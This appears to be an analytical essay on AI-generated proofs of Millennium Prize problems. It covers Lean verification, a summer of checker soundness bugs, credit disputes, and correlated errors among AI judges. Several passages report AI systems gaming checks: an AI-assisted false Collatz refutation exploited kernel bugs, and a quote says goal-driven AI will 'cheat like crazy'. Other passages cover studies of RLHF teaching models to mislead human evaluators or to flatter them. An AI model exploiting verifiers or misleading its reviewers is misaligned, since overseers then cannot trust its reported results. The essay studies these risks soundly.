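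The similarity between the proofs does not settle where OpenAI's idea came from. Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method like the pair's. That could be because both drew on public work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster said at first that he was making no accusation, but later told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI had known more than it let on. OpenAI's training records might show who is right, but the Lean proof cannot, because it would be equally valid wherever the idea came from.

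Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. Mathematicians find errors partly by showing one another drafts. Gamburd worries that they will start to guard their work, as Niccolò Tartaglia did in the sixteenth century, when he shared his solution of cubic equations only under an oath of secrecy.

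### Correct but not understood

Two weeks after the announcement, NPR found that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct." Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also attributed mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check, but added the condition "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

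Experts believed Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its ideas, before anyone had checked the details. A program had checked OpenAI's proof, but experts could not yet explain the ideas behind it.

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and needs serious rewriting before it can teach anyone much. Buckmaster called it "terribly written". He said his own paper was not well written either, because he had rushed it out.

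Thurston worried about this kind of loss, which also has a practical side. Buckmaster hopes that a deeper understanding of the equations would give people new tools for studying turbulence and aircraft lift. An answer to the prize question alone does not provide those tools.

The economist Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, thinks the shortage of understanding will make people who can supply it more valuable. His evidence is an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. After trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, readers trusted all news less, including the newspaper's own, but visited its site more. Universities and funders may not respond the way these readers did.

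### The paper and the Lean proof

Lean checked the Lean code, but the paper is a separate text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that their arguments differ.

They first show how this can happen with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the Lean proof compiled. The compiled proof does not check the original argument, which is wrong because at x = 0 its factorisation gives −1 while the expression equals 1.

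One of their examples from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation that one solves for an unknown function, given a function F. The lemma bounds the solution, N⁻¹F, and its derivatives up to order m:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

Each side measures the largest values that a function and its derivatives take, up to the order shown. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F where the paper needs m + 4. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and controlling one more derivative of F improves the bound by the same factor. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which leaves a sum of terms like 1/|k|³ that is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fifth and sums terms like 1/|k|⁴.

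In another example, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to bound an effect of the pressure, and the resulting bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check of the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen does not expect the mismatch between the code and the paper to be fatal, and that OpenAI told the newspaper its models might have found two distinct proofs. The result is therefore as secure as it was before. But Lean has not checked the paper's argument, so mathematicians who study the paper to learn why fluids can blow up have to look for errors in the ordinary way.

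### What is a solution for?

On September 11, twenty-five Fields Medal winners published an open letter complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. They wrote that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. Maynard, who signed the letter, told NPR that the episode could have shown what people and AI can do together, but that human decisions had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle."

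The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with something he agrees with, that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

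$$\begin{array}{c}0,\;1,\;8,\;27,\;64\\ 1,\;7,\;19,\;37\\ 6,\;12,\;18\\ 6,\;6\end{array}$$

He noticed that if you start with nth powers, this always ends in a row of the number n!, which is 6 for cubes. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but playing with these rows helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them.

Gowers objected to the letter's claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics and that solving problems is only a means to it. He said some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared a bitter split. He also suspected that most signatories cared less about what individuals understand than about what the community understands.

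The problem remains despite his objection. Someone who wants to understand fluids can still work on OpenAI's paper, but someone who mainly wanted to solve the Clay problem has lost the chance.

Gamburd's criticism goes further. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. He thinks the danger will come when mathematicians accept and build on a certified proof that nobody could ever understand. They would then accept theorems on authority, as medieval Christians accepted articles of faith, and the authorities would be the proof checker and the company that owns the AI system.

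Gamburd considers the objection that mathematicians already rely on many results they have not checked. He answers that an ordinary published proof is like a promissory note, because anyone with the right training can ask to see the argument. But he also says that people can presumably read OpenAI's 166 pages, so by his own test this proof is still a promissory note. He gives too much weight to the company's authority, since OpenAI published its Lean files and anyone can run the check without trusting the company. His warning applies better to a proof that is too long or too strange for anyone to follow.

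On September 21 OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to help review and communicate its results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' letter. The group may help with unreadable papers, but OpenAI wrote that the group would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics".

### More results than readers

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Later that month, at a Royal Society meeting in London, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers while keeping details of other results secret. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the meeting that the companies were doing only part of the job.

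Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced three more results and published two of them. One proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is related to how little space a needle needs to turn around. The other refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third concerned another Clay problem, on whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

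OpenAI was treating its result much as a cautious author treats a new proof. But until it publishes the proof, other mathematicians have no argument to read and no Lean files to run, so they have only OpenAI's word for the result.

### Fluids that nobody pushes

In a November 20 post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), Tao listed three newer results according to how well people had "digested" them. Digestion is the fourth of the five stages he had described that summer.

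The most digested proof was by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who showed that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. AI helped them heavily, but their proof is readable and has a Lean version. OpenAI's agents had announced the same result in September.

Alpöge and Buckmaster then presented a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can also blow up without an outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's and would refute version A of the Clay problem. They too published a Lean proof. Tao called the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it still needed rewriting to a professional standard. The strategy is to use a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

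The result mathematicians understood least was Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he obtained with an unreleased version of Claude and published only in Lean. The proof has about 17 million lines, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library jointly confirmed the part that covers the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge said that Claude often "outpaced" him. Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

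Tao expected people to need some time to digest this proof, but he noted that they could at least ask its human author questions. Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper can ask the company's mathematicians, though OpenAI says its agents found the argument.

### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on September 11 with its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), which welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled", hoped for "waves of new human understanding" and called the institute's process for awarding prizes "deliberately unhurried". Gamburd saw the word "apparently" as a first small case of an institution allowing that a theorem may be true because of a certificate none of its members had read. The word also accurately describes a result that experts believe but have not finished examining.

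OpenAI said it would not claim the prize money. Clay could still face a hard decision about credit, because its rules allow it to include in the award people whose earlier work was crucial to a solution. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Grigori Perelman had earlier turned down Clay's prize for the Poincaré conjecture, partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

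In early December the institute had still not awarded a prize for either problem. When the BBC asked about the Riemann hypothesis, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The BBC also reported that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. For the Riemann proof, the BBC presumably meant the Lean organisations' joint confirmation, since Alpöge had published no readable version.

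The rules also require more than a valid proof. The Estonian commentator Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and the mathematical community must then accept it over two years before Clay considers an award. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof within 17 hours, but under Clay's rules it cannot win a prize before late 2028. Arthur Jaffe, who helped found the institute in 1998, had argued in 1993 for a clear line between proved and unproved results.

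## What does a machine-checked proof still ask people to trust?

Hardly anyone had read the proofs behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, so mathematicians' confidence in them rested mostly on Lean. In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three critics of program verification from 1979, argued against relying on such checks. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) responds to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released in October, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI had pointed out that Lean had checked 162 of them. DeMillo and Lipton answer that somebody still has to check the definitions and the checker, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct.

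They write in the main text that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", but their conclusion is milder. They do not want to outlaw Lean proofs, and they count a Lean check, along with human examination and later applications, among the grounds for rational inference. If so, a check gives some support, and the disagreement is about how much.

### Who checks the definitions?

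DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for polyhedra, which mathematicians accepted long before they had settled on a definition of a polyhedron. An AI system that translates a conjecture into Lean might get a definition subtly wrong, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Changing a definition can easily make a checked theorem mean something other than what it appears to mean. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. Lean then accepted the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which is valid under that definition because 1 × 0 is 0. Several of Lean's standard auditing commands reported no problem, and only someone who looked up the definition of the plus sign would notice the change.

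How much this matters depends on who wrote the definitions and how many other people use them. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis more or less like this:

$$\forall s\in\mathbb{C}\;\big[\,\zeta(s)=0\,\wedge\, s\neq 1\,\wedge\, s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\to\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12\,\big]$$

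The formal statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are well-known zeros of the zeta function. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 separately. A person has to judge that these exclusions are harmless.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before any AI system proved it. In the same project they proved Dirichlet's theorem, that if a and n have no common factor, infinitely many primes leave remainder a when divided by n. A badly wrong definition would probably have got in the way of such proofs. After Levent Alpöge released his proof on November 20, the Lean and Mathlib communities isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two different tools to confirm that his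 library proved exactly that statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) prints their joint statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

DeMillo and Lipton say that a specification able to capture an open problem is a massive and delicate piece of software. The specification for the Riemann hypothesis was one line, resting on definitions that many people had already used. Their objection is stronger for the October manuscripts, which cover seventeen branches of mathematics and probably include many concepts that nobody had formalized before. DeMillo and Lipton report that mathematicians spend days working out whether the AI understood the question, but they do not name a case.

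They also predict that provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, because people never stop refining the definitions. Lean accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September.

### Who checks the checker?

According to DeMillo and Lipton, a reader of a Lean-checked paper has to trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on trusting software. Thompson showed that a compiler could plant a hidden flaw in the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, even when the source code looked harmless.

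The first item on their list does not belong there, because the kernel applies the same test no matter who or what wrote the proof. The translation matters because it determines which statement is being proved, but a mistranslated argument either fails the check or happens to be a valid proof.

The kernel does need trust, although it is small enough for people to inspect closely. Lean can also export a certificate as plain data, which other programs can check without running any code that came with the proof. A second checker reduces the risk further. For any particular false proof,

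$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{first accepts})\times P(\text{second accepts, given that the first does}).$$

Suppose each checker would wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. If the second program is a copy of the first, it will accept the same false proofs, so the second check adds nothing. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, a claim that events that summer had tested.

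### The summer of soundness bugs

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the method they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. From 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the refutation, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, but the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in each checker.

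On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account, which says they pushed a fix within an hour. They described the fault as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's underlying logic.

DeMillo and Lipton say that nanoda missed the error because of "shared architectural blind spots". The developers say that the bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, and that nanoda's maintainers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof had passed an older version of nanoda. He thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

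Other evidence from that summer supports DeMillo and Lipton better. lean4lean, another checker, did have the Collatz bug, because that part of it was translated from the official kernel. Lean's release notes record a different bug, for which nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel, while the developers believed that lean4lean was unaffected. So each outside checker shared one of the bugs with the kernel, and neither appears to have shared both. The sum above also treats false proofs as random accidents, but a person who wants a false proof to pass, or an AI system under pressure to produce a result, can look for one that both programs accept. Terence Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy to achieve" it (*'Proof by intimidation'*, February 2026).

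The published accounts of the bugs describe false proofs that exploited them, but no accepted theorem whose proof depended on them. DeMillo and Lipton don't name one either. People can also recheck old proofs. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a page from its public test bench, shows a kernel written from scratch accepting the whole of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

Tao, quoted by DeMillo and Lipton, called the episode the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people had found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that for all he knew a monstrous new one would turn up the next day. Lean's home page, by contrast, has claimed that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which DeMillo and Lipton rightly call a false promise.

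### One false lemma

DeMillo and Lipton's most alarming claim, which they call the Single Point of Collapse, is that a single undetected flaw could bring down the whole body of machine-checked mathematics. The claim rests on the fact that, in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, so if P is also false, Q must be true.

A false lemma in a library affects only the theorems whose proofs use it. Each certificate records what it depends on, so a program can list those theorems, and after a repair the corrected kernel rejects any proof that still needs the flaw. The danger is greatest when nobody has noticed the flaw and an automated prover is searching for the easiest proof, because a contradiction makes every statement easy to prove. A false technical lemma might not attract attention as quickly as a refutation of the Collatz conjecture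 would.

Sutherland and others checked the Riemann proof after the July repairs. HeadTopics reports that the checker nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps for five of them. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the joint statement, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound.

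These proofs do not end the regress, since some program had to check them, and they do not cover the processor on which con-leche runs. Testers of verified systems found their bugs in parts like these, which the proofs left out. But a hidden flaw of the kind Thompson described would now have to be in the compilers for several languages and let the same error through in each. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. It could also be wrong if the theorem were stated incorrectly or the axioms contradicted one another. Logicians have shown that Lean's rules are consistent if ordinary set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent.

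### What use is a proof nobody has read?

Even if the definitions are right and the checkers work, DeMillo and Lipton ask, "So what?" They value a proof because other people can use its techniques elsewhere. They say a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that knowing this bit is no more enlightening than knowing the trillionth digit of π.

One bit can be useful if other results depend on it, as topologists found with Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number π(x) of primes up to x satisfies

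$$|\pi(x)-\operatorname{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}\qquad\text{for } x\ge 2657,$$

where li(x) is a standard estimate that anybody can compute. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, the number of primes has 98 digits, and the bound on the error has only 51. Before November 2026 this was a conditional guarantee. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's theorem can now drop the condition without reading a line of his proof. Many other results in number theory depend on the hypothesis in the same way, as *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian report on the verification, points out.

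DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply. They say that nobody systematically goes through mathematics "detaching *if* clauses", and that a result conditional on a conjecture remains valid whether or not the conjecture is true. Schoenfeld's theorem would indeed still be true if the Riemann hypothesis were false, but it would then guarantee nothing about primes, so anyone who relies on its bound also relies on the hypothesis.

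Their argument about ideas is stronger. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so the certificate probably changed few minds. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. A certificate does not explain either, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

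An unread proof does not necessarily stop further work, although DeMillo and Lipton write that it "freezes mathematics in its tracks". By November 22 Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, had posted a draft guide to the methods in Alpöge's proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathematicians were also still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. DeMillo and Lipton note that mathematicians honour illuminating second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the first proof. Mathematicians can still look for a good second proof after an ugly first one, although fewer may want to.

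### One talk at the American Mathematical Society

As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem choose one interesting theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody to explain the result, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society rejects little except unintelligible papers and supposed elementary proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct.

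This is close to Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert talk on anything they publish. It would take few resources, and it suits the problem of definitions, since a specialist in the audience can ask what a term means or point out that someone has already proved the theorem. A company would also lose some reputation if its representative could not answer.

How well a speaker answers questions is a poor test of whether a proof is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He might well have struggled with audience questions about a theorem in which the Lean community had full confidence. A fluent speaker can also defend a false theorem, as the Princeton seminar on Grunwald's theorem showed.

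DeMillo and Lipton also object that experts are now reportedly prescreening selected OpenAI manuscripts, because these referees know where the work comes from and what outcome the company expects. Since referees in mathematics usually know whose paper they are reading, the better objection is that authors should not choose their own referees.

### Compared with a human reader

DeMillo and Lipton compare the record of machine checking with certainty, a standard that human referees cannot meet either. After years of work, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. This led Hales to look for a way to check it by computer, according to the Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that in 2020 Peter Scholze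 asked the formalization community to check one of his proofs because too few people knew the subject well enough, and that the community had confirmed it half a year later. Granville told Live Science that he suspects even some well-known and closely examined human proofs have problems.

Human readers also share blind spots, and their mistakes take longer to repair. Grunwald's error stood for fifteen years, while Kumar's false refutation stood for three days before somebody reported the bug. A computer can also recheck everything Lean has ever accepted. If experts have vetted the statement of a long proof and several up-to-date checkers have accepted the proof, the remaining risk is almost certainly smaller than it would be after ordinary refereeing. But human readers are better at noticing that a theorem is not the one its author meant to prove, or that a result is too good to be true.

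By OpenAI's count, Lean had not checked 560 of the October manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton mention that OpenAI withdrew and revised several papers because of errors, and treat this as evidence against automated checking, but they do not say whether Lean had checked any of those papers. If it had not, the errors show why the other unchecked manuscripts need either a formal proof or a reader.

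## When does consensus find errors, and do those conditions hold for AI work?

The 560 October manuscripts that Lean had not checked need readers, but agreement among readers has a mixed record. It took a crowd of experts about a week to reject Deolalikar's proof, but Grunwald's false theorem stood for fifteen years. Cases like these suggest five conditions under which agreement is good evidence that a proof is right:

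- Readers can inspect the steps. Granville and Soundararajan could trace their suspicious result to a faulty lemma because Goldston and Yildirim had written the lemma down.
- The readers are competent and do not all make the same mistakes. The number of cubics on the quintic convinced people because physicists and geometers had reached it by unrelated methods.
- Authors answer questions, and lose standing when they are wrong.
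- Other people use the result in ways that would expose a mistake.
- There are few enough claims for readers to give each one the time it needs.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. A lemma that hundreds of people use may be safe to rely on even if its referee was careless.

### Five readers and a blind spot

Suppose five people read a flawed proof, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing the error. That figure is only illustrative, but it is not far-fetched: in Matthew Inglis's experiment, 27 percent of the mathematicians accepted a short proof that the others rejected. If the five readers err independently, the chance that all of them miss the error is

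$$0.3^5=0.00243,$$

or about 0.24 percent. Now suppose that 10 percent of errors lie in a blind spot that all five share, as the special behaviour of the prime 2 did for the readers of Grunwald's theorem. If each reader still misses 30 percent of errors overall, the chance m of missing an error outside the blind spot must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9m = 0.3, so m is 2/9. The chance that all five miss an error is then

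$$0.1+0.9\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^5\approx 0.1005,$$

or about 10 percent, which is forty times higher. Testing the readers one at a time would not reveal the difference, since each still misses 30 percent. Adding five more readers would not help much either. Ten independent readers would all miss about six errors in a million, but ten readers with the shared blind spot would still miss 10 percent.

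### Do AI systems make different mistakes?

AI systems could supply many more readers, and people often consult models from several companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model marking another's work will also accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so the models overrated weaker models.

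Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

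Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Here it was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

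Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on such tasks. The comparison favors people, because the right answer was defined as whatever most people had said. But the pattern is similar in forecasting, where answers can be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

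Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But independent readers are little use if they are much less competent. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the first three models, at 93.3 percent.

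Counting votes may also make the problem look worse than it is for mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. In mathematics, a lone dissenter who would lose a vote can often prove the point, as Shianghao Wang did with his counterexample, so a panel may need only one member who sees the error and can demonstrate it. However, some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would not come with a counterexample.

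Evidence about proofs themselves is mixed. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems, and seven models then graded the same proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of them, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 and others also graded too generously. All seven models are older than the systems that wrote the October manuscripts, and newer ones may be stricter.

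Dividing the work also seems to help. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general-purpose judge agreed poorly with people, but a set of five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for the steps, scored 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. That score comes from 80 examples that the researchers had used while developing the judges. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders who received an AI-generated summary of each proof felt that they found errors faster and more accurately.

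### Convincing without being correct

Inspecting a proof helps only if reading the steps makes it easier to tell good proofs from bad ones. Developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. People compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the system towards answers the reward model rates highly. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the system learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism and warns that in mathematics it can lead to confident but incorrect proofs.

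Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training AI systems on human approval affects people's ability to judge their work. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an AI system's answer to a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, the systems won approval 6 to 14 percentage points more often but were hardly more often correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers about the stories 24 points more often, and wrong programs 18 points more often.

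In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind this study. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The system being trained saw stories cut so short that, in more than 85 percent of cases, it could not have worked out the answer. The original team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the system no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments, did not use human evaluators, and accept that training on approval can create a reason to mislead. But the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads systems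 to mislead people.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied a related question without those flaws. They tested two families of open models at successive stages of training and asked three other AI models to judge whether the answers were right. The models became much more accurate, but their explanations did not become more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of one model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems would have fooled a judge who saw no explanation. Judges who read its explanations caught 72 percent of such answers before the model was trained on preferences and 60 percent afterwards.

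Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on competition problems. The students judged answers correctly 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the explanation, a small difference that gives no sign that the explanations helped. Explanations did help AI judges that had to respond without working through the problem, raising their accuracy from 55 to 85 percent. A mathematician reading a research proof may be more like those judges than like the students, since she could not easily have found the answer herself.

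People can also become confident quickly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' average confidence on one set of questions rose from 21 to 76 percent after short conversations with an AI assistant. Their accuracy was 50 percent before and 47 percent afterwards.

An assistant can be persuasive without making false claims, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found no link between how persuasive a system was and how many inaccurate claims it made, after controlling for the total number of claims. None of these studies tested specialists reading research proofs, and such readers have more time and know more about the subject than the participants did. The risk is greatest for the 560 unchecked manuscripts and for the prose that accompanies checked proofs.

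### Who answers, and who uses the result?

An AI system has no career to lose if it publishes a false theorem, so a person or a company has to answer for it. Alpöge could answer questions about his Riemann proof, but some of the people who submit AI proofs to Bloom's website could not answer questions about theirs. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, but a company that releases 722 manuscripts can recover from several bad ones more easily than a young mathematician can recover from one.

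A human name on a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites findings that more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained invented references. It also cites an estimate that AI very likely wrote 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. AI-written reviews also threaten independence, because two reviewers who paste a paper into the same model are in effect giving one opinion.

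Human review was already unreliable. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, two committees judged some of the same papers, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that one committee would have rejected about 57 percent of the papers the other accepted. But the committees judged interest and novelty as well as correctness, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they would have missed a mistake in a proof.

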